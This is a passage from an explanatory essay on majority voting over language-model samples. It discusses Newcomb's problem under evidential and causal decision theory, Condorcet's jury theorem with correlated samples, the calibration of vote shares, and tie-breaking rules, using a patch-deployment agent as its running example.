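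Independence protects the rule from choosing dominated options, but it doesn't make the rule transitive. With only three possible outcomes, the preferences of someone who follows it can't form a cycle, but with four or more they can. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used this fact to look for cycles in human choices. In one of their sets of gambles, each gamble had three equally likely prizes in pounds:

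- X pays 15, 15 or 3.
- Y pays 10 whatever happens.
- Z pays 27, 5 or 5.

X beats Y with probability 2/3, Y beats Z with probability 2/3, and Z beats X with probability 5/9. Someone who always picks the option more likely to win will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

The experiment gave 100 people 11 such sets and asked for every choice twice. Apparent cycles can come from slips, or from pooling people with different but consistent preferences. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, used the repeated choices to separate slips from real preferences. On the set above, nobody showed the predicted cycle both times, but 26 people showed the opposite one both times. They chose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, which fits regret theory better. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, later summarised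 the estimates across all 11 sets as 11% for the predicted cycle and 18% for the opposite one.

Birnbaum concluded that the data refute the most probable winner as a description of how people choose. Butler (2020) replied in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?* that the results generally support the original finding of intransitive choice, and that the study had left open the direction of any cycles. This reply defends the claim that people sometimes choose in cycles, but does little to support the most probable winner as the explanation. In Birnbaum's later experiment, 22 people faced each choice 60 times. Seven showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least part of the time, while most were consistent with transitivity.

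The rule has better support as a shortcut for choosing between lotteries whose expected values are equal or similar. Blavatskyy describes it this way, and cites experiments in which people did favour the most probable winner when two lotteries had equal expected values. The rule needs little calculation, and in such cases someone who cares only about the average payoff loses little by using it. The expected utilities of deploying and holding the patch differ by 6.35, so this reasoning does not apply to that choice.

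## What happens when the samples reason by different decision theories?

Two samples can use the same facts and payoffs, both maximise expected utility, and still recommend different actions. Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use in the calculation, and a model trained on both sides of the argument may reason either way. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969.

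### Two answers to Newcomb's problem

In the version from *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), a Predictor examines each participant and then offers two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The participant can take the opaque box alone or take both. The Predictor is very rarely wrong. It has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the participant to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

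*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) summarises the two lines of reasoning that Nozick found. People who take one box nearly always get $1 million, and people who take both nearly always get $1,000, so it seems best to take one. But the million is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both yields $1,000 more either way. In the *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 31% of philosophers endorsed taking one box and 39% endorsed taking both. Among 48 decision theorists, 21% endorsed one and 73% endorsed both.

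Evidential decision theory turns the first line of reasoning into a rule, and causal decision theory does the same for the second. For a state that the action cannot affect, such as the contents of the box, the two rules maximise

$$EEV(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,u(a,s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad CEV(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

These are the evidential and causal expected values. The first uses the probability of the state given that the agent takes action $a$, and the second uses the same probability for every action. Suppose the Predictor is right 99% of the time and utility is measured in dollars. On the evidential calculation, one box is worth

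$$0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

and two boxes are worth

$$0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

so one box is better by $979,000. On the causal calculation, if the million is there with probability $q$, one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000q$ and two are worth $1{,}000{,}000q + 1{,}000$. Two boxes are better by $1,000, whatever $q$ is.

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues point out in *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021) that causal and evidential decision theory are both versions of maximising expected value. They differ only when an action is evidence about something it doesn't cause. Installing a patch isn't evidence about whether the patch was sound, so the earlier calculations give the same result under both theories.

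Majority voting only counts answers, so it uses neither kind of probability and isn't a version of either theory. A program can take the vote whether the samples follow one theory, the other or a mixture.

### What a predictor has to predict

Suppose a model takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem in 55% of its samples. An agent that calls it once takes both boxes 55% of the time. A vote of 101 samples does so about 84% of the time, and a vote of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time. Judged only by its choices, the 1,001-sample agent would look like a committed causal decision theorist, although 45% of its samples reason the other way. If rewording the prompt lowered the two-boxing share to 45%, the same agent would look like a committed evidential decision theorist.

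Voting also makes the agent easier to predict. If the Predictor can't foresee the random draws, its best guess about a single sample is "both boxes", which is right only 55% of the time. To be right 99% of the time, it would need to know the random numbers and the state of the hardware, since server load can change a model's output. For the vote of 1,001 samples, the same guess is right 99.9% of the time, and the Predictor only has to know which answer the model gives more often. A vote of about 540 samples is enough for 99%.

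An accurate Predictor has to predict the scaffold's output, because that output determines which boxes the agent takes. Suppose the model takes one box in 99% of samples, but the script ignores the answers and always takes both boxes. A Predictor that studied only the model would fill the opaque box 99% of the time, and the agent would collect $991,000 on average. A Predictor that also read the script would always leave the opaque box empty.

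Suppose the Predictor runs its own copy of the whole agent once and acts on the result. If the model leans 55–45 towards two boxes, the agent that calls it once averages about $450,000, because the copy takes one box 45% of the time. The agent with 1,001 votes averages less than $2,000. If the model leans 55–45 towards one box, the single-call agent averages about $550,000 and the voting agent more than $999,000. This small change in the model's leaning therefore raises the single-call agent's average by about $100,000 and the voting agent's by nearly $1 million.

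*Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test* raises a similar question about people. If the sum in the transparent box rises from one cent to $100 million, almost everyone switches to two boxes at some point. Close to that point, tiny fluctuations in the brain determine the choice, and it isn't clear that any predictor could foresee them. A language model is at the corresponding point when each sample is equally likely to choose one box or two. Voting doesn't help there, because the majority of any odd number of samples is also equally likely to go either way.

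Software agents can face Newcomb-like problems without a super-accurate predictor. Epoch AI describes these as problems in which an agent's decisions are informative about similar agents, such as its copies. Suppose two companies run agents on the same model, and both agents must decide whether to retry a crowded server at once or wait. Each does better by retrying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both wait than if both retry. If the model gives one answer 55% of the time and the other 45%, two single samples match 50.5% of the time, while two majority votes of 1,001 samples each match more than 99.8% of the time. To someone who doesn't know which answer the model gives more often, one voting agent's choice is therefore very strong evidence about the other's. Evidential decision theory takes this evidence into account and causal decision theory does not, so voting can itself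 create a case in which the two theories recommend different choices.

### How current models answer

Models seem to mostly agree on the standard Newcomb problem. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a blog post from June 2025, found that all the models it tested favored taking one box. DeepSeek-R1 gave a reason that applies only to software, namely that it is deterministic and a good predictor could model its reasoning. A commenter on the LessWrong version noted that models can change their answers on a second run, and had seen DeepSeek-R1 do so on another philosophical question.

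*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* repeated the exercise in early 2026 with seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, and all seven took one box. The author calls this an exploration and would have liked thousands of runs per model. The models' stated confidence still varied between attempts, and Qwen3-Max answered the question the first time but declined the second.

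The post also includes a variant suggested by the writer Brian Tomasik, in which $1,001 replaces the $1,000,000. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. DeepSeek and Grok both calculated that one box was worth about $990 and two about $1,010, but Grok still chose one box. Those are the evidential values for a predictor that is right 99% of the time. At that accuracy both theories recommend two boxes, so by its own figures Grok's choice followed neither. One box has the higher evidential value only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time.

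The author also asked the models about the Smoking Lesion, a problem in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer but smoking itself is harmless. Qwen3-Max declined to answer, and the other six chose to smoke. Causal decision theory recommends smoking. Evidential decision theory is usually thought to forbid it, because smoking is evidence of having the gene, though the theory's defenders dispute this. Functional decision theory recommends both taking one box and smoking, because it treats a choice as the output of a function that may also be running elsewhere, for example in the Predictor's model of the agent. Sorting samples into causal and evidential ones is therefore a simplification.

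The largest set of questions is DTBench, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes 407 questions that test reasoning about such problems and 130 about the model's own attitude, which have no right answers. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the first kind right, compared with the 40% expected from guessing.

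Comments from the DTBench team under *Opus 4.7 Part 1* give some idea of how much those attitudes vary. Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with evidential theory on 8 questions in a single run. In updated results, it fell short of full agreement on 17, excluding questions that also test other things. This increase is only indirect evidence of variation, but it would occur if the model gave the evidential answer to some questions in one run and a different answer in another. DTBench also provides little information about functional theory, because functional and evidential theory give the same answer to nearly all of its questions.

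A vote over samples from one current model would then seldom change the answer to the standard problem, and mixing models may not add much variety. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, David Freeborn asked a range of models the 2020 PhilPapers questions and found that they often agreed where philosophers disagreed. The 55–45 split is more realistic for unfamiliar problems.

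### Weighing each theory by its stakes

When the samples do split, a program could read their shares as credences in the two theories. The majority vote then follows whichever theory has more than half, as My Favourite Option would. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, recommends weighing the theories instead. His Meta Decision Theory maximises

$$MEV(a) = c \cdot EEV(a) + (1-c) \cdot CEV(a)$$

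where $c$ is the credence in evidential theory. With the usual sums, one box is better when

$$979{,}000\,c > 1{,}000\,(1-c), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c > \frac{1}{980} \approx 0.1\%$$

If the opaque box holds $1,001 and the predictor is perfect, evidential decision theory favours taking one box by $1, and causal decision theory favours taking both by $1,000. Taking one box is then better only if $c$ is above 99.9%, whereas the vote requires half of the samples in both cases.

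If vote shares were credences, one sample in favor of taking one box would outweigh 100 in favor of taking both. The argument therefore needs very little credence to work, but vote shares are too crude a measure of credence here, because one garbled answer in 101 could determine the decision. Similarly, one wild payoff estimate could reverse the decision about the patch.

MacAskill's main evidence is that our intuitions change with the stakes, which Nozick had also noticed. In one of MacAskill's cases, the opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million children, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Taking both boxes for the gum seems clearly wrong. In another, the transparent box is certain to hold the wish, and the opaque box holds either nothing or an identical wish plus a stick of gum. Here, leaving the certain wish behind seems clearly wrong. In both cases, evidential decision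 theory recommends taking only the opaque box and causal decision theory recommends taking both, so a vote over samples that each follow one of these theories gives the same answer both times.

A further case puts both choices together. Boxes A and B are the opaque and transparent boxes of the first case, and C and D are those of the second. The predictor never errs, and it fills an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave that box's transparent partner. Compared with the best choice by each theory's lights, the options lose:

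| Boxes taken | Loss on the evidential calculation | Loss on the causal calculation |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | Nothing | 1,000,000 lives and a stick of gum |
| A, B and C | 1,000,000 lives, less a stick of gum | 1,000,000 lives |
| A, C and D | A stick of gum | A stick of gum |
| All four | 1,000,000 lives | Nothing |

MacAskill concludes that the agent should take A, C and D, although it knows neither theory recommends this. Like the staged rollout, that option would get no votes, because evidential samples would name A and C, and causal samples would name all four. Holding a separate vote on each pair wouldn't help, because the same theory would win both votes.

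Two cases from MacAskill and colleagues are harder to dismiss as a clash of intuitions about high stakes. In the first, the transparent box holds $980,000 and the opaque box may hold $1,000,000. If the predictor is 99% accurate, both choices have an evidential value of $990,000, so evidential theory ranks them equally, while causal theory favours taking both boxes by $980,000. Someone with 90% credence in evidential theory and 10% in causal theory should surely take both, since causal theory favours it and evidential theory doesn't count against it. A vote with samples split in the same proportions might also favour taking both, but the result depends on how the evidential samples break the tie. Taking both gets about 55% of the votes if they choose at random, but only 10% if they all default to one box.

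In the second case, lives depend on the agent's choice, and the agent can pay $5 for a book that proves which theory is correct. A sample that treats evidential theory as certain predicts that the agent will take one box with or without the book, and a sample that treats causal theory as certain predicts that it will take two. On either prediction, buying the book only loses $5. The samples therefore vote unanimously against buying it, however evenly they split between the theories, which seems reckless when lives are at stake.

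### The evidentialist's wager

The wager extends this argument to agents who care about everyone's welfare. MacAskill and colleagues change the prizes to doses of a cure for a fatal disease, with one dose in the transparent box and ten or none in the opaque one. If the predictor is 99% accurate, taking one box saves 8.8 more lives in expectation under evidential theory, while taking both saves one more under causal theory. Someone with only 1% credence in evidential theory should still take both boxes, since $0.01 \times 8.8$ is less than $0.99 \times 1$. Taking one box would be better only if the evidential stakes were more than 11.25 times as large.

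Other people who reason as I do can make the stakes that large. If my taking one box is evidence that they will do the same in similar situations, evidential theory counts the lives they would save. Causal theory doesn't, because my choice has no effect on theirs. If my taking one box raises the probability that each of them does so by one percentage point, about 1,025 such people would add the missing 10.25 times my own stakes. Since the future may contain an enormous number of people, MacAskill and colleagues conclude that an altruist should usually follow evidential theory even while thinking it is probably false, and they say the same about functional theory.

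A widely used language model could have more than 1,025 copies running, and they probably answer more alike than strangers would. But the copies matter to the wager only if they face similar choices and the agent values what they achieve. An agent whose payoffs cover only its own company's servers has no reason to count the other copies.

### Are the two theories' values comparable?

This weighing assumes that $979,000 of evidential value and $1,000 of causal value are measured on a common scale. Gustafsson denied that total and average utilitarianism have one, and someone could deny it here too. MacAskill and colleagues reply that both decision theories take the agent's values as given and differ in the probabilities they use, so both should use the same value function. This is convincing when the values come from outside the agent, such as when a company writes the payoff table.

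Comparing the two theories is harder when the values must be derived from the agent's preferences, because nobody's preferences fit both theories. MacAskill and colleagues use a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce that covers preferences under a supposition. When the supposition is trivially true, both theories place the same requirements on preferences, so the values derived in that case can be used for both.

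A critic might suspect that this scale is rigged, since it makes the stakes so much higher for evidential theory. MacAskill and colleagues answer with a case in which the stakes are higher for causal theory. An agent can give a charity $10,000 from one box and possibly $20,000 from the other, while an evil twin, who always makes the same choice, has boxes with half as much money and gives it to a cause that undoes the charity's work. Causal theory still favours taking two boxes by $10,000, but evidential theory now favours taking one by only $4,800. This shows that the scale doesn't always favour evidential theory, but not that the scale is right. A causal theorist can accept that both theories value a dollar equally and still say that the $979,000 is only good news about a box that someone has already filled, not a gain from choosing well.

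Even with a common scale, anyone who is unsure which decision theory is right should presumably also be unsure which rule to use for weighing the theories, then which rule to use for choosing that rule, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and leave it unsolved. They also accept that we should give some credence to My Favourite Theory, which forbids hedging. A program stops the regress only because its programmer chose a rule and wrote it into the scaffold.

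## How much evidence is a vote when every voter is the same model?

If a model classifies a patch as sound in 26 of 40 samples, the 65% vote share is only a rough guess at the probability that the patch is sound, because all the samples come from one model and may share a mistake. The true probability could be higher or far lower, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which, because that depends on how the model's errors are spread over questions of this kind.

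### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. A group votes between two alternatives, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the theorem with two premises:

- Competence: every voter is right with the same probability $p$, and $p$ is greater than one half.
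- Independence: learning that some voters are right doesn't change the probability that another is right.

For odd-sized groups, which avoid ties, the probability of a correct majority then rises with group size. It approaches 1 because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes converges to $p$, which is above one half.

With $p = 0.68$, the majority of three voters is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability $0.68^3 + 3 \times 0.68^2 \times 0.32 = 0.758$. Eleven voters reach 89.7% and 41 reach 99.2%. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a simple lower bound for any odd number of voters $n$:

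$$\Pr(\text{majority right}) \ge 1 - e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$$

For 41 voters the bound is 93%, somewhat below the exact figure.

If samples met both premises, a model that is right on 68% of yes-or-no questions would become almost always right by majority vote over 41 samples per question. Repeated sampling can't achieve this. The samples are independent in one sense, although the usual explanation for the failure is that they aren't.

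### Independent draws with shared mistakes

For a fixed model and question, each sample is drawn at random without access to the others, so the samples are independent by construction. Bay and Yearick (2026) checked this in *When More Sampling Hurts*, using records of a small Llama model that had attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. If something besides chance affected whole sessions, the success rate on a problem would vary between sessions more than expected by chance. The correlation from this source was about 0.0007, which is practically zero.

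The person running the program doesn't know whether the model tends to be right on this question. If they learn that one sample is right, they have some evidence that it does, so they should think the next sample is more likely to be right too. Similarly, tosses of a coin of unknown bias don't influence one another, but a run of heads is evidence that the coin favours heads.

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, traces much of the disagreement about the theorem to whether the problem is fixed or drawn at random from a large class. Independence is a safe assumption if the problem is fixed, but nobody knows whether the voters are competent on that particular problem. If the problem is random, a good track record can support competence, but independence fails.

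In the patch case, thousands of calls could establish that the model answers yes 65% of the time. Each sample is then correct with probability 0.65 if the patch is sound and 0.35 if it is faulty. The company can't tell which figure is the model's accuracy on this question without knowing whether the patch is sound, which is what it was trying to find out.

Jurors who never speak to each other can also make the same mistake, since they hear the same witnesses and may reason in similar ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes and warns against assuming that votes are independent merely because no vote affects another. Samples have even more in common than jurors. All 40 come from the same model, with the same gaps in its training, and if there is a false claim in the patch notes that a test passed, all 40 start from that claim.

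Dietrich and List (2004) give the closest classical model in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. They prove that, as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority converges to the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading, which is typically below 1. For a vote over samples, "misleading" has to cover anything in the prompt or the model that makes a wrong answer more common than the correct one.

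### A model that is right on most questions

Suppose every question has two possible answers. On 80% of questions each sample is right with probability 0.8, and on the other 20% each is right with probability 0.2. A single sample is then right

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

of the time. An endless vote always returns the model's more common answer, so it is right on every question of the first kind and wrong on every question of the second, for an accuracy of 80%. Voting adds 20 points on four fifths of the questions and takes away 20 points on the rest, a net gain of 12.

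To find the correlation between two samples, start with the probability that both are right:

$$0.8 \times 0.8^2 + 0.2 \times 0.2^2 = 0.52$$

If the samples were independent, this would be $0.68^2 = 0.4624$. The difference, 0.0576, is the covariance. Dividing it by the variance of a single right-or-wrong result gives the correlation:

$$\rho = \frac{0.0576}{0.68 \times 0.32} \approx 0.26$$

Survey researchers have long had to deal with this kind of correlation. Ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten people from ten households, because members of a household tend to agree. The standard correction, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, is the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would give an equally precise average. For $n$ samples with correlation $\rho$ it is

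$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

As $n$ grows, this rises toward a limit of $1/\rho$, about 3.8 here. Ten samples are worth 3.0 independent ones, and 40 are worth 3.5.

The formula comes from the variance of the share of samples that are right. With independent samples, this variance would be $0.68 \times 0.32 / n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. With correlated samples, it is larger by the factor $1 + (n-1)\rho$ and never falls below 0.0576, because the share of right samples on any one question settles at 0.8 or 0.2. A researcher who wants to measure the model's average accuracy of 0.68 therefore has to ask more questions, since even a million samples of a single question would give a share near 0.8 or 0.2.

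### What the limit does not govern

In this example, an endless vote is about as accurate as a vote of four independent samples, since three independent voters would reach 75.8% and five would reach 80.9%. A second example shows that this match is a coincidence.

Suppose each sample is right with probability 0.9 on half the questions and 0.45 on the other half. A single sample is right 67.5% of the time, almost the same as before. The correlation is 0.23, so the limit on the effective sample size is slightly higher, at 4.3. Yet as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of the majority vote approaches only 50%. It rises from 90% toward 100% on the easier half, but falls from 45% toward zero on the harder half, where the wrong answer is slightly more likely than the right one.

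| Number of samples | Independent voters, each right 68% of the time | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 75.8% | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 80.9% | 76.5% | 69.9% |
| 11 | 89.7% | 79.3% | 68.3% |
| 41 | 99.2% | 80.0% | 63.0% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Endless | 100% | 80% | 50% |

In the second example, accuracy rises by about two points before it falls. A small vote gets most of the gain on the easier questions, while the model's odds on the harder ones are so close to even that the losses build up slowly. A company that tested votes of three and five samples would see an improvement, and could then reduce accuracy by scaling up to 101. Bahuguna notes that Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 and attributed it to a mix of easy and hard questions.

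A majority vote can approach perfect accuracy even when the votes are correlated. Suppose each sample is right with probability 0.9 on half the questions and 0.6 on the rest. The correlation is then 0.12, which limits the effective sample size to 8.3, but the majority's error rate still falls toward zero as the number of samples grows. Aksu proves that with two possible answers, this error rate approaches the probability that shared circumstances make each voter more likely to be wrong than right, setting aside exact ties. The effective sample size describes only how closely the vote share concentrates around the average accuracy.

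Philosophers have looked for a premise weaker than Condorcet's that still guarantees that larger groups do better. One such premise, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is Tendency to Competence. It allows voters to be worse than chance on some problems, as long as their probability of being right is 0.55 at least as often as it is 0.45, 0.8 at least as often as 0.2, and so on. The first example meets this condition, but the second doesn't, because the probability is 0.45 half the time and never 0.55. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a jury theorem with more defensible premises than Condorcet's, and conclude that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. A program's designer can't assume even that more votes are better than fewer, because a model may well lean slightly towards the wrong answer on many questions.

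### How much repeated sampling adds

Most real questions have more than two possible answers, which helps the vote because the right answer can win without a majority. In Bay and Yearick's records of the small Llama model, a single sample was right on about 27% of the problems. The vote reached 45% by about 64 samples and barely changed from there to 256. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems on which the model was usually wrong.

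At least one of the 256 samples was right on 88% of the problems. On nearly half of all the problems, the model produced the right answer at least once but the vote did not pick it. Accuracy would keep improving with more samples if a program could check each answer, for instance with a proof checker, whereas voting stops improving once the model's most common answer is clear.

The researchers also analysed records of 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama 3 models. On grade-school mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter model was right in 77% of single samples and 87% of votes, and every problem had at least one right sample. Across both models and two sets of problems, the correlation between samples of the same problem ranged from 0.41 to 0.61. For measuring a model's average accuracy, 10,000 samples of one problem therefore gave about as much information as two independent samples. Treating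 256 samples per problem as independent would make the error bars about eleven times too narrow. These models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but the reasons for the limits apply to any model.

In Bahuguna's study of graduate-level science questions, voting hurt on most questions for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B because their most common answer was often wrong. Bahuguna formed the hypotheses on 47 of the 198 questions and registered them before analysing the other 151. Voting hurt on 60.3% of those 151 questions for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama, so the result wasn't a pattern picked out after the fact. The largest loss on a single question was 47 percentage points and the largest gain was 70.

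The main caveat is that the study covers one benchmark and two small models that don't reason at length before answering. Bahuguna tried to add three reasoning models but couldn't get comparable results within a small budget. One wasn't available from the hosting service, and the other two often reached their output limit before giving an answer. It is therefore unknown how often voting hurts reasoning models on these questions.

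Stronger models gain little from voting when they work as agents. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models tools to search a collection of documents, read a document and submit an answer. Each model made ten attempts at each of 200 questions that require facts from more than one document. A vote over three runs added 2.0 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.5 for GPT-5 and 0.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. A vote over ten runs added 4.4 points for Llama, 2.0 for Claude and 0.9 for GPT-5, but lowered Gemini's score by 0.4.

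Mehta attributes the small gains to early mistakes, such as a poor first search, that affect the rest of the run. If most runs begin with the same poor search, they tend to end in the same wrong answer. About 61% of Claude's errors, but only 25% of Llama's, came on questions where the model followed at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs. This is consistent with Llama gaining the most from the vote. However, on the hard questions where models were consistently marked wrong, about 30% of the answers were right but worded differently from the answer key, as when a model left out someone's middle name.

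### Panels of different models

One possible remedy is to ask different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

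On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The nine models' votes therefore had an effective sample size of $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.39)$, or about 2.2 independent votes. This figure stayed between 1.9 and 2.5 on three other datasets and with different prompts. Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60.

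Kohli also measured the panel's accuracy, which an effective size of two doesn't determine by itself. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items. In a simulation where each model kept its own pattern of errors but made them independently, the majority was right on about 94%. The nine models averaged 67.5% individually and the best scored 71.8%, so the panel beat a typical member but barely beat the best one. On the other three datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, though identifying the best model requires an answer key. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to the simulated result, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse than a plain vote on another.

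Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the human annotators often disagreed too. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

The models can also lean the same way on live decisions. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) collected daily calls on 24 large US stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek between February and November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock, they all said "buy" at least 95% of the time, even after the market had fallen. Models that make the same call are right or wrong together, so the correlation between their results was 0.96, and the three models were worth 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, versus an estimated 64.9% for independent voters. The data cover one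 market over nine months, and most of the stocks are technology companies, so the exact figures may not carry over to other decisions.

### When a vote share can be read as a probability

The same count means very different things in the two worked examples. Suppose that sound and faulty patches are equally common and that the model is equally accurate on both. In the first example, the model says yes either 80% or 20% of the time, depending on the question. A vote of 26 to 14 is $4^{12}$, or about 17 million, times as likely at the 80% rate as at the 20% rate. The company can therefore be sure that yes is the model's usual answer, and the usual answer is right on 80% of questions. The probability that the patch is sound is therefore 80%, although the vote share is 65%, and it would also be 80% after a vote of 40 to 0.

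In the second example, the model gives the right answer either 90% of the time or, on hard questions, 45% of the time. It therefore says yes 90% or 45% of the time if the patch is sound, and 10% or 55% of the time if it is faulty. A yes share of 65% is closest to 55%, the rate for a faulty patch and a hard question, and the patch has only an 8% chance of being sound. A narrow win is evidence against the winner here, but a vote of 36 to 4 would make the winner almost certainly right.

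The company cannot tell which example it is in, no matter how many times it samples the one question. A vote share can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers with a 65% share are right 65% of the time, and likewise for other shares. Checking calibration requires other questions with known answers.

In the experiments, vote shares were often poorly calibrated. Bahuguna grouped the science questions by the winning answer's vote share:

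| Winner's vote share | Winner right, Qwen2.5-7B | Winner right, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

For Qwen, only a large majority was much evidence that the answer was correct, and even then the answer was wrong nearly half the time. For Llama, the vote share carried almost no information about whether the answer was correct. Each group has 35 to 84 questions, so small differences between the rows could be chance, but the gap between a vote share above 75% and an accuracy of 28.6% is too large to be chance.

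The program can't fix this by using the model's confidence in each answer. Bahuguna measured the odds Qwen gave its chosen answer letter over the next-best letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the winning answer, these odds were typically hundreds of millions to one, presumably because the model's reasoning had already determined the answer before it wrote the letter. Among samples for the same question, confidence did not detectably differ between right and wrong answers.

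The agents' vote shares were more informative. On the document questions, answers that all three runs agreed on were right 87–88% of the time for Llama, Claude and GPT-5, but only 73% of the time for Gemini. GPT-5's runs all agreed on 55% of the questions, and Mehta's figures imply that the vote was right on about 70% of the rest. Agreement therefore helps to identify the safer answers, but even unanimous answers were sometimes wrong. Over ten runs, the average gap between vote share and accuracy ranged from 9 percentage points for Llama to 17 for Gemini.

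Unanimity among different models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Strong models' errors often persist when a question is reworded. Bahuguna cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. On 60% of the errors, the model gave the same answer to at least 80% of the reworded versions of the question.

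A company could therefore use 65% as the probability that its patch is sound if the same model and prompt had produced similar votes on many earlier patches of the same kind, and about 65% of those patches had turned out to be sound. A record of routine updates is little help with a patch that rewrites the database, because the model may be wrong about that kind of patch far more often.

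## How do ties and the grouping of answers decide the outcome?

To have a program pick the most common answer, a programmer must decide which answers count as the same and what to do when two tie for the most votes. The formula for the vote doesn't specify either, and either decision can determine what an agent does.

### How often votes tie

If a model gives two answers with equal probability, the chance that an even number $N$ of samples splits exactly in half is

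$$\Pr(\text{tie}) = \binom{N}{N/2}\frac{1}{2^N} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}}$$

If a model is equally likely to call a patch sound or unsound, the probability of a tie is 24.6% with 10 samples and 12.5% with 40, so quadrupling the number of samples only about halves it. Ties are much rarer when the model favors one answer. If it calls the patch sound 65% of the time, the probability of a tie with 40 samples is 1.9%.

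An odd number of samples prevents ties when there are only two different answers, but ties can still occur when there are more, as in a 2–2–1 split. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) drew eight samples per multiple-choice question about long videos, and the vote tied on 4.0% of the questions in one benchmark and 6.3% in another. The right answer was among the tied ones in well over half of these cases.

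Votes tie more often when the answers are complicated. In *Diverse by Reasoning*, Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) had committees of different models forecast events, and used a similarity measure to pick a winner when the answers were sets or lists. Ties affected 22.3% of decisions on the simplest questions and 80.6% on the hardest.

### Rules for breaking ties

One common rule breaks a tie by choosing the tied answer that appeared first. For independent samples of one prompt, this is equivalent to choosing among the tied answers at random with equal probability, because every order of the samples is equally likely given the final counts. Unlike a new random choice, the rule gives the same result whenever someone recounts the saved samples.

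*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) breaks ties at random in its simplest method, and in another uses the model's stated certainty for each answer.

Breaking ties alphabetically is biased, because every tie between "deploy" and "hold" goes to "deploy". With 10 samples from an evenly divided model, the agent would deploy 62.3% of the time. In the forecasting study, where the committees scored about 0.3 on the benchmark, alphabetical order scored 0.022 below random tie-breaking and reverse alphabetical order scored 0.010 above it. Chetlapalli and colleagues also tried more principled rules, such as preferring the answer with more models behind it. None did detectably better than 300 arbitrary rules, and the choice of rule mattered about as much as the differences between committees that they set out to measure. They recommend random tie-breaking because it is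 unbiased.

Using model probabilities to break ties can help when the answers come from different models. Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems*, took one answer from each of three small models and broke ties by the average log-probability that all three assigned to each response. This raised accuracy on a set of science questions from 83.9% with random tie-breaking to 89.0%. With three samples from a single model, accuracy rose only from 85.88% to 85.97%.

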